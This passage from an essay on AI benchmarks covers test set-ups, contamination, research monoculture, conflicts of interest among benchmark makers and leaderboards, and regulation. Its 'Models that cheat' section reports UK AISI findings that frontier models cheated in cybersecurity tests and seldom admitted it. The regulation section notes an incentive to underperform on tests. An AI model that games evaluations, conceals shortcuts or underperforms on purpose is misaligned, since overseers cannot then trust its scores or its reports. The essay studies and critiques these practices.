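Which set-up is better depends on what the reader wants to know. ARC Prize wants to compare models through the same minimal interface, and thinks a truly general AI should manage with it. OpenAI wants the test to match the way its customers use the model. A buyer choosing between the two companies' products should care more about the adapted scores, provided both companies had the same freedom to adapt. The standard scores are more informative for a researcher who wants to know how well a model copes in conditions it was not built for. However, the same interface suits some models better than others, and GPT-5.6 Sol had been trained to rely on reasoning that the standard software discarded.

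If outsiders can build any software around a model, the choice of model may hardly matter. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, more than three times the model's official score. This is weaker evidence than a result on hidden games, because an outside company can test its software on the public games while designing it. It still suggests that a weaker model with good software can score as well as a stronger model without it.

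A similar dispute arises when a leaderboard lists a single open-weight model beside a commercial service that combines several models. Suppose the service asks three models the same question and returns the majority answer. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, although none of the models has improved. Real models share many mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller. Epoch's pooled FrontierMath runs give some idea of the possible benefit. GPT-5 seemed unlikely ever to solve half of the problems, even with repeated runs, while all the models together solved 57%. But Epoch counted a problem as solved if any run got it right, and a real service would also have to recognise the correct answer.

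The seller of a service that combines several models can argue that customers buy the answer and don't care how many models produced it. A developer of open-weight models can reply that anyone could combine its model with others in the same way, so the table compares a combination of models with a single model that could be part of one. Both are right, because the service's score is useful to someone who wants answers at a given price but is little help in choosing a single model to download. Like adapting the set-up, combining models changes the ranking whenever only some entrants do it.

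### Models that cheat

A model can also raise its score by breaking the rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it reaches its goal by a shortcut that the rules ban or that lies outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability tests, and warns that a model may appear to have solved a difficult problem when it has only exploited the test.

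AISI ran each model 475 times on its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. According to CyberScoop, the models rarely volunteered that they had cheated, and when users challenged them, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

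The rate at which a model cheats sets an upper limit on how many points cheating can add to its score. The actual gain can be smaller because some attempts fail and a model sometimes cheats on a task it could have solved honestly. In AISI's tests, cheating could have added at most 14.1 points to GPT-5.4's score and 9.1 points to Claude Opus 4.7's.

Suppose model A solves 70% of tasks and never cheats, while model B solves 60% honestly and cheats successfully on another 20%. B scores 80% and beats A if the scoring program misses the cheating, but scores 60% and loses if the program counts those runs as failures. AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, which makes such reversals more likely. If stronger models always cheated more, cheating would exaggerate their lead without changing the order. AISI's rates come from its own cybersecurity tests rather than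 a public leaderboard, but a five-point difference in cheating rates, like that between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, could decide a close contest if nobody checked for cheating.

### Gains on new and hidden questions

Defenders of benchmarks reply that the models have improved a great deal, though inflated scores exaggerate the progress. The best evidence of improvement comes from tests whose answers the models could not have seen.

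Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof that a computer can check in the formal language Lean. Epoch AI reports that 17 of the problems have since been solved, all after the training cutoff of every model it has tested. That count includes solutions found outside Epoch AI's tests, with or without AI, so it is not a score. But when a model does solve one of the problems, contamination can't explain the result, and a faulty answer key is unlikely to, because a computer checks the proof.

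ARC Prize guards against contamination by recognising a state-of-the-art score only on puzzles it has not published (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on such puzzles and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, both under the standard set-up that OpenAI had criticised for holding its models back, so neither published answers nor a favourable set-up can account for the rise.

Models can also score lower on new questions than on familiar ones. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right in the second round of a test called First Proof. That same week, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest part of the corrected FrontierMath. The gap need not mean that either score is inflated, because FrontierMath, unlike First Proof, requires a final answer that a program can check.

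These results are good evidence that much of the recent improvement is real, but weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the leading models. ARC Prize's hidden puzzles protect against leaked answers, but the test set-up could still suit one company's models better than another's.

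## Whether shared contests narrow what researchers try

The leading AI models of recent years are nearly all large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. Branford and Kraft suspect that the pursuit of top scores discourages researchers from trying anything else. A defender of benchmarks can answer that researchers tried plenty of other methods and dropped them because they scored worse. Either explanation could account for the field's reliance on one method, so that reliance does not settle the argument.

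### A few datasets from a few places

There is good evidence that researchers rely on a small number of tests. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they use. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a task has n datasets, and papers have used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, then

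G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where the sum runs over every pair of datasets, counted in both orders, and x̄ is the average number of uses. Koch and colleagues multiply the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small numbers of datasets. The corrected figure is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose a task has four datasets, and papers have used one of them 70 times and the others ten times each. G is 0.45, and the corrected figure is 0.60.

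The median task in 2020 also had a coefficient of 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020, though by less in language processing. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses.

Researchers also often test their models on datasets made for a different task. In the median task, these borrowed datasets made up 57.8% of uses. The figure was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. Only about 7% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that task. Most tasks had more datasets of their own than borrowed ones, but researchers used them less.

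Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration is healthy, because a community has to work with a test for a while to learn how useful it is. Researchers can also try many methods on one dataset, as they did on MNIST. The study's data begin in 2015, two years after the boom in neural networks started, so they can't show that relying on a few datasets caused the boom.

### The monoculture argument

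Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarks narrowed the field's methods. In farming, a monoculture is a single crop grown for high yields at the expense of variety, and they use the term for a field that pursues one line of research and judges it by one standard. They draw on 45 interviews, archives and a count of the methods in 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018.

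In their account, benchmarks at first made the field more varied. In 1987, Wayne's first speech competition set a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a hidden Markov model, a statistical program from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's narrowly won. The following year, when five more teams took part, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

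For the next 25 years, researchers competed on benchmarks with many methods, including decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks. With the data and computers of the time, these were about equally accurate. Editors and theorists also cared about qualities besides accuracy. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave researchers a reason to develop methods that could learn from little data.

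The neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 upset this balance. Its design closely resembled one of LeCun's from 1989, but graphics chips let its makers train a version with 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000. Researchers found they could keep raising scores by making networks larger and training them on more data. Other methods did not benefit nearly as much from the chips or the data.

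Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks made neural networks the safe choice. A researcher who needs a record score to publish does best by slightly improving the current winner. Large networks are hard to explain and use a lot of data and electricity, but none of this lowers their scores. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the gains from adding data and computing power might shrink but were at least "guaranteed", while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* makes a similar argument and adds that large networks in turn increased the reliance on benchmarks, because their opacity made it harder for reviewers to judge them by anything except their scores.

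Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level, so the other methods lost share in a growing field. By this count, the word "monoculture" overstates the change, as does the claim, repeated by Eriksson and colleagues, that the other methods rapidly faded away. Benchmarks also can't fully explain the rise of neural networks, since the field used them for 25 years without settling on one method. Koch and Peterson accept this and give chips, large datasets and corporate money much of the credit, but they argue that benchmarks helped turn an advantage in accuracy into dominance.

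### Kitcher's model

A field can suffer when every researcher chooses the method most likely to work, even though each choice may seem sensible. Kitcher (1990) explains in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that once many people are working on the best method, one more adds little and might do more good on a less promising one. He mentions Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to face problems it could not overcome. He thinks geology was better off because a few geologists kept working on it anyway.

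In an example of the model with invented numbers, a field has 100 researchers and one problem to solve. Method A succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n + 10) if n researchers use it, and method B succeeds with probability 0.3m/(m + 10) if m researchers use it. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the field's total chance of success is the sum of the two probabilities.

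| Researchers on A and B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 54.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| 70 and 30 | 52.5% | 22.5% | 75.0% |
| 60 and 40 | 51.4% | 24.0% | 75.4% |

The best split is about 60 to 40. Kitcher found, surprisingly, that researchers who care only about credit can come close to it. Suppose solving the problem earns a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 100 use method A, each has a 0.55% chance of the prize, but the first to switch to B would have a 2.7% chance. Others have a reason to switch until 70 use A and 30 use B. Each researcher then has a 0.75% chance, and nobody would gain by switching.

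A leaderboard can remove researchers' reason to switch methods. Suppose researchers get credit only for this year's top score, and method B needs several more years of work before it can compete. Anyone who switches to B has no chance of credit, however few rivals there are. So nobody chooses B, and the field's chance of ever solving the problem falls from 75.0% to 54.5%.

Competition for credit can also fail to produce the best split of researchers when there is no leaderboard. If B's chance of success could never exceed 5%, the best split would still put about 17 researchers on it. But the first researcher to switch to B would have a smaller chance of winning the prize than before, so nobody would switch. The loss in this case is only about two percentage points.

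Kitcher also considers methods that achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. Suppose each method needs 30 researchers to reach its maximum chance of success, p, which is 60% for A and 30% for B. With a fraction x of those 30, the chance is p(3x² − 2x³). If everyone is using A, a researcher who switches to B alone has a 0.1% chance of winning the prize, compared with 0.6% for staying with A. But if a laboratory of eight switches together, each member has a 0.66% chance. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once may make a field more flexible.

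The model shows how competition for credit could narrow a field, but it isn't evidence that this happened in AI. The researchers in Kitcher's model know how promising each method is and can switch methods freely. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* considers whether such models simplify too much to describe real scientific communities, and Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses that it is hard in practice to move scientists from one method to another. Real researchers can also earn credit without topping a leaderboard, which helps to explain why papers on the older methods kept appearing.

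### How an unpopular method won

The history of neural networks is evidence against the idea that contests suppress unpopular methods. By the early 2000s, neural networks had fallen out of favour because they were slow and difficult to train. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around deep learning and says that it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds. He thinks the change might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems also considers the rise of deep learning a triumph for benchmarking.

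On this view, the field converged because it had found something better. Koch and Peterson describe a public argument in 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers could make it work without understanding why. LeCun replied that ignoring a working method because it had no theory yet was like "looking for your lost car keys under the street light". A critic of benchmarks could use the same comparison, since researchers may favour whatever a leaderboard can measure.

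Both upsets in Koch and Peterson's history came after a long wait. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s when one won in 1987, and the winning network of 2012 resembled a 23-year-old design. The contests allowed each method to be recognized fairly once it was good enough to win, but they could not have sustained work on it before then, when researchers in Kitcher's model would have had the least reason to choose it.

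### Who changed direction

Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied how individual researchers responded to the rise of deep learning. They identified 5,359 people who published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and followed their papers there until 2022. They used a program to score, from 0 to 100, how similar each person's new papers were to their earlier ones, and called this score persistence.

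From 2013, a 10-point rise in a researcher's persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but those papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations than others from the same conference and year. This citation gap was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Prolific researchers and long-established teams changed direction less. For prolific researchers, this may have been sensible, since they had the most to lose by starting again.

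The falling citations fit either explanation of the convergence. Researchers might have stopped citing older approaches because neural networks were better, or because benchmarks had made it hard to get noticed with anything else. The penalty for persistence is also uncertain. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent ones were only about one percentile point behind, a difference that chance could explain. A high persistence score doesn't necessarily mean loyalty to an older method, because someone who had worked on neural networks since 2003 could score highly.

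Even so, many established researchers did not quickly adopt the winning method. Their reluctance may have preserved some variety, since Kitcher lists perseverance and personal investment among the traits that can keep a useful minority working on an unpopular method.

### Judging ideas instead of scores

*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes that reviewers judge papers mainly by their ideas. An author would state an idea about how models work, name a pattern that should appear if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it. Benchmarks would still help check whether a result holds more widely, but a paper would not need a record score.

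Diaz-Rodriguez illustrates this with a hypothetical study. A simplified analysis suggests that language models stick more closely to a topic when given a longer prompt, so the similarity between prompt and answer should generally rise with prompt length. A researcher tests this on several open-weight models, using passages of 10 to 200 tokens from 200 private documents. A flat or falling trend in these models would count against the idea. An older kind of network, which lacks the mechanism behind the idea, serves as a control and should not show the pattern. A small laboratory could afford this experiment, though under present habits a reviewer might ask why it left out the newest models.

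The main objection is that ideas are harder to judge impartially than benchmark gains. Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges that researchers might unconsciously adjust a small experiment until it confirms what they hoped, and that many people trust benchmark gains because they are harder to manipulate and easier to evaluate consistently. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that explicit predictions and control experiments can make targeted tests at least as rigorous.

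This answer is reasonable for experiments but weaker for reviewers, who would still have to decide which ideas deserve attention. Church recalled that before shared tests, reviewers tended to favour their own school of thought. The proposal also accepts patterns that hold only roughly, so a friendly reviewer could see a success where a hostile one sees a failure. But private testing and specially adapted set-ups show that scores are easier to manipulate than the objection assumes. A conference could compare the two standards by giving the same papers to several groups of reviewers, asking some groups to judge ideas and others to judge scores, and checking which groups agreed more among themselves.

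### Telling the causes apart

Benchmarks, the success of neural networks and the cost of computing could each have narrowed the field. Comparing areas of research can help separate these causes. If reliance on a few datasets were the main cause, areas that relied on them less should have kept more variety. Language processing does not fit this pattern well, because its reliance on the same datasets grew more slowly than in other areas, yet Koch and Peterson describe how the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, helped end the search for new designs. Neither study counted methods separately for each task, so this is only weak evidence that datasets were not the main cause.

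*From inference to prediction* (2026) looks at other sciences and finds that deep learning and AI have grown faster than overall scientific output since 2015 in all four broad domains it examined. Many fields in those domains lack a strong leaderboard culture, which suggests that researchers adopted the methods because they were useful. But logistic regression, an older statistical method that is easier to interpret, remains well established in medicine, and the study links this to differences in how fields validate their results. That supports Koch and Peterson's view that a field's standards affect which methods survive. Medical researchers may, however, keep using logistic regression because it suits their questions, whatever their reviewers prefer.

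Contests with randomly assigned rules would give clearer evidence. An organiser could run many contests on the same task, half rewarding accuracy alone and half also rewarding learning from fewer examples. Within each half, the organiser would randomly give some contests a small computing budget and others a large one, then count the kinds of method people entered. Since entrants would all know equally well which methods had succeeded before, a difference between the prize rules would show the effect of scoring, and a difference between the budgets would show the effect of computing costs. If nearly everyone chose neural networks in all four versions, past success would be the most likely explanation, though entrants might also be choosing what they had been taught.

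These contests would last weeks or months, but an unpopular method may need decades of work. A funder could test the longer-term effect by choosing several neglected methods at random and supporting research on them for ten years, with enough money for suitable chips and software. If those methods caught up with neural networks while similar methods without support did not, the field probably abandoned them too early. If they remained less accurate and were no cheaper or easier to explain, the field was probably right to move on.

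## Who picks the contests and who pays the referees

A funder who wanted to revive a neglected method would still need a test to judge it by, and companies now have a large say in which tests people notice. They choose which results appear in their launch announcements, write some of the tests themselves and pay several of the organisations that rank their models. This gives readers good reason to ask who chose a test and who paid for it, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

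### Choosing what to announce

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded which benchmarks 11 developers highlighted when releasing models in 2025. They chose ten companies and the non-profit Allen Institute, based on their standing on Chatbot Arena and in Stanford's AI Index. They read the announcements of 139 releases by hand, and 112 of the releases highlighted at least one benchmark. They left out model cards, the longer documents that describe a model's testing and risks, because they wanted to know what companies tell the general public.

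The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) each appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 each appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the releases. The fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%.

The 63.2% figure overstates how hard the announcements are to compare. Suppose two companies each report ten tests and have four in common. Only one company reports 12 of the 16 different tests (75%), yet 40% of each company's results are on shared tests. The figures for the popular benchmarks are better evidence that comparison is difficult. If developers chose their tests independently, two releases picked at random would both report AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

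A company that can choose which tests to report can make its model look like the winner without misreporting anything. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each model wins ten of 20 tests by luck. If each company announces only the ten tests its model won, each model will appear to have beaten the other every time.

Dropping a test can also make newcomers harder to compare with leading models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models had their strongest results. Several leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, so their developers had a good reason to move to harder tests. But a company may also leave out a test to save money or improve its image, and readers can't tell the reason from a blank in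 a table.

Companies also present the same test as measuring different abilities. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems that its creators describe as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba's labels included "post-training" and "text". Some of these labels are defensible, since programming takes reasoning, but a buyer who sees a high score for reasoning may not realise that the score comes from programming problems.

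Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 came wholly or partly from a developer that used them to promote its own model. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. A company that writes a test can favour what its model does well, even unintentionally, and it knows the test before its rivals do. It may also have the staff and money to write a better test than a university could. For example, OpenAI paid engineers to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench, and later published evidence against the version it helped make.

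Baack and colleagues argue that criticism of a benchmark does little to reduce its popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after that review. Companies kept using the benchmark, but the criticism may still have had an effect, because the benchmark was new that year and might have spread even faster without the review.

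### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The next month OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and advertised a score of 25.2% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Fortune (2025) reported that the public did not learn that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until the day OpenAI unveiled o3.

More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. An Epoch AI contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that contributors had not known who was paying. According to the post, most believed the questions and answers would stay private and only Epoch AI would run the test.

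Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

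Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before o3's unveiling. Even then, it did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. The contract had never barred Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started work, and to publish such arrangements without waiting to be asked.

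Branford and Kraft say that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its model on the problems, and that deals like this invalidate the idea of evaluation. The second claim goes too far, because the arrangement gave OpenAI an opportunity to gain an unfair advantage but does not show that OpenAI used it. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so paying for the benchmark did not guarantee OpenAI first place.

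The 50 problems with secret solutions offer a partial check. A model trained on the solutions OpenAI has should do worse on these 50, but with so few problems, a small gap could be luck. If a model solved 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, and the two sets were equally difficult, luck would be an unlikely explanation only if the model solved about six or fewer of the 50 (12%). The check could therefore catch a model that had memorised many solutions, but would probably miss one that had gained five percentage points from them. OpenAI also has the wording of the 50 problems, so it could hire mathematicians to solve them.

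### Arena's customers

In March 2024, LMSYS described Chatbot Arena as an open-source project by its own members and researchers at Berkeley's SkyLab. The organisers formed a company in April 2025, the same month as the disputes over Llama 4 and private testing. In September 2025, they began selling AI Evaluations, a service that uses visitors' feedback to give model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of model performance.

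The service grew quickly. In June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced $100 million in annualised revenue in *$100M in eight months*. That figure is recent income scaled up to a full year, so Arena was earning a little over $8 million a month. Constantin reported that customers pay for what they use, and that Angelopoulos acknowledged the income was not recurring. An unhappy customer can therefore cut its spending quickly.

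Arena's valuation has risen just as fast. Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that the January 2026 valuation was nearly triple that of May 2025. In October, Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners led an investment that valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

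TechCrunch (2026) asked how Arena's founders could build a neutral benchmark when the companies they rank also fund them. The investors Arena has named are mostly venture capital firms, not model developers, but some of these firms own stakes in developers. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025. Because the two firms back rivals, they have no shared interest in which of those companies ranks first.

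Arena has a serious case for its neutrality. Visitors vote blind, the ranking code is public, and the same written rules apply to customers and non-customers. Arena says that large laboratories submit more versions because they develop more models, not because it gives them special treatment. Angelopoulos calls the site "free and independent" and says the income keeps it running. Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair, since a company would gain little publicity from winning a contest that people believed it had bought.

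Blind voting protects the ranking from voters who prefer a famous name, but not from the organiser's decisions. Arena chooses how to correct for style, how often each model appears, when to retire a model and which tables to publish. Any of these decisions can move a model up or down, and often several options are reasonable. An organiser could favour its customers by repeatedly picking the reasonable option that suits them, without changing a vote or even noticing the pattern.

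Competition between customers limits this danger. If Arena favoured Google over OpenAI, OpenAI could complain and take its business elsewhere. But customers may also want the same thing, such as the freedom to test many versions privately. A rule that helped all the large laboratories and hurt universities would not make any of those laboratories leave. The risk that Arena favours its paying customers as a group is therefore greater than the risk that one company buys first place.

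Arena extended its rankings to safety when it announced the October investment, releasing an Alignment Index that covers behaviour such as taking actions the user did not ask for and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), reported that Arena argues the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary table, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. A low safety ranking could harm a developer more than a low ranking for writing style, so Arena's customers have more reason to press for favourable rules.

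Other sites have the same business model. Design Arena is free for the public, and frontier laboratories pay for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and benchmarking on launch day. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that the site's annualised revenue reached $60 million in July 2026.

### Judges who sell training data

Some companies keep their test questions secret, which makes it hard for developers to train on the answers. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, accept this advantage but point out that a company with secret tests may also sell training data to the developers it judges. Their main example is Scale AI, which runs the SEAL leaderboards and listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it ranked their models. After the paper appeared, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI. Scale AI also helped create Humanity's Last Exam, so its influence extends to tests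 that other people run.

A company in this position might deliberately write questions that suit a customer. Bansal and Maini focus more on what could happen even if everyone acts in good faith. People who write example answers to train a model pass on to it their own preferences about length, tone or detail. If the same people later judge the model, they may prefer its answers because it has learned to write as they do.

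They simulated this with AI models in place of human experts:

1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had similar Chatbot Arena ratings, each answered the same 10,000 instructions.
2. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (model A) and another on Claude's (model B).
3. Both copies answered 805 new questions.
4. GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had answered better.

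| Judge | Preferred model A | Preferred model B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which trained A | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude, which trained B | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Model A narrowly won when its own trainer judged and lost heavily when Model B's trainer did. Across both judges, Model A won about 45% of the comparisons, so Model B may have been better. If the two judges were equally biased, each shifted the result by about six percentage points towards the model it had trained, which is enough to change the winner between close rivals.

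The experiment is weaker evidence about human judges. Earlier research found that language models recognise and favour their own writing, and human experts may do this less. The experts who judge a model may also not be the people who wrote its training data. Bansal and Maini say they did not see this effect in the SEAL rankings, so they have shown a possible source of bias, not an actual case.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models' quality, speed and price, runs the same set of tests on every model itself, so developers can't report only the tests they win. Its measurements are the largest entry in a list of the most-used benchmarks in *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of evaluation results, with 8,104 runs.

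The company sells subscriptions to its research and does private benchmarking for businesses, including AI companies. Its founders say that nobody pays to appear on the public site. They also say they test models through accounts that developers can't recognise, so developers can't give them a better version than the public gets. These accounts help guard against cheating by developers, but they don't remove the company's own interest in keeping its customers.

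Artificial Analysis changes its tests as models improve. In January 2026 it dropped AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro from its main index and added harder tests, some of them its own. Baack and colleagues had ranked those three among the four most popular benchmarks in the 2025 announcements, so the company was willing to drop tests that developers liked to quote. But whoever chooses the tests in a combined index influences which model wins. Replacing a mathematics test with an office task helps developers whose models are good at office work. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that researchers know much more about raising a score than about creating a meaningful test for the best models.

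### Scores in law and government

Some benchmark results now have official consequences. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. This is less strict than Branford and Kraft suggest when they write that the Act requires benchmarking of all three qualities. The Article gives the European Commission the task of encouraging the development of benchmarks, but it does not name a benchmark or set a pass mark, so a provider can choose a flattering metric until official standards specify which to use.

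Article 51 concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lists benchmarks among the tools for judging them. It also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so a developer can't stay out of the category just by avoiding tests.

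Article 51 also reverses the usual leaderboard incentive, because a high score could bring a developer more obligations. Regulators therefore have to watch for models that score lower than they could, a problem that safeguards against inflated scores do not address.

The United States government has used benchmarks to compare AI models from different countries. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It found that the best American model was ahead on almost all of them. It also reported that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse and more likely to repeat Chinese government narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

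NIST had been the neutral examiner in Wayne's speech contests. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants other countries to buy American AI, so the government now has an interest in who wins. That interest does not make the DeepSeek results wrong. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computers can repeat the tests that use public questions, but outsiders are less able to check the results on tests the government keeps private.

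### Correcting a false ranking

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the criteria for that classification. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer can request a reassessment after six months, and it can also go to court.

Private leaderboards offer much less recourse. Arena's April 2026 policy lets people send feedback by email or on GitHub, but does not describe an appeal process, a deadline for replies or an outside person who could decide a dispute. Arena's organisers can act quickly when they accept something is wrong, as they did with Llama 4, but a developer who disagrees with them has to persuade them or criticise them in public.

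Public criticism works best for those who already have an audience. ARC Prize began publishing results from a second test set-up after OpenAI objected to the official one. Cohere's researchers spent months collecting data before they published their complaints about Arena, and a small university group might not have had the staff to do so. If a rival of OpenAI suspects an error in FrontierMath, it also can't see the problem and answer from Epoch AI without OpenAI's written permission.

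Customers who choose a model because of a false ranking are in an even weaker position. They rarely have the data to find the mistake, and if the ranking is later corrected, they still can't recover what they spent building a product on the wrong model.

### Finding out whether payment matters

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" disclosing their business ties with the developers they judge. Readers could use a list of customers to decide where to look for bias, but couldn't tell from it whether there was any. If most of the top ten models came from paying customers, the evaluator might be favouring them, or the companies with the best models might also have the most money to spend on evaluation.

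It would be more informative if evaluators disclosed when each developer became a customer, because researchers could then compare that developer's results before and after. Suppose developers climb an average of four places on an evaluator's table after they start paying but only one place on other tables, while developers that never pay do equally well on both. The three extra places would then need an explanation.

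A paying customer could also rise in the rankings without favouritism, because it may learn what voters like and build its next model accordingly. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at models that a developer released before it became a customer and has not changed since. Nothing the developer learned later could have improved those models, so if their ratings rose after the contract began, compared with other models of the same age, the evaluator's own choices would be the more likely cause.

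Applying this analysis to Arena would require contract dates and a full record of votes with the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* does not name the customers or say what they pay, and Arena releases only part of its voting data. The analysis would also be difficult if every leading developer were already a customer, because researchers would have no similar developers to compare them with. They could still examine how much each one spent, and whether results changed when spending rose or fell.

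FrontierMath needs a simpler disclosure. Epoch AI could publish each model's score on the 50 problems with secret solutions beside its score on the rest. If only OpenAI's models did worse on the 50, the difference could not be because those problems were harder. Testing many models would reduce the influence of chance, but because models often fail on the same problems, testing ten models would tell researchers less than testing one model on ten times as many problems.

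## Whether better rules can repair the contest

Publishing FrontierMath scores in two parts would be a small rule change. Researchers have also proposed larger ones, including secret exams, limits on private testing and a separate profession of test makers. Most of these reformers think contests are a sound way to compare models but organisers run them badly. Other critics doubt that a better-run contest would be enough, because somebody still has to decide what it rewards.

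### New questions for every contest

Researchers at Kaggle call live competitions the gold standard for evaluating generative AI. The organiser collects unpublished data and keeps the answers hidden. Everyone enters within the same period, and the organiser scores all entries on the same data, then retires it. A model can't have memorised questions that nobody had written when its training ended.

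*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites an example of the problem this solves. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Even if the recent problems were somewhat harder, that would hardly explain such a gap.

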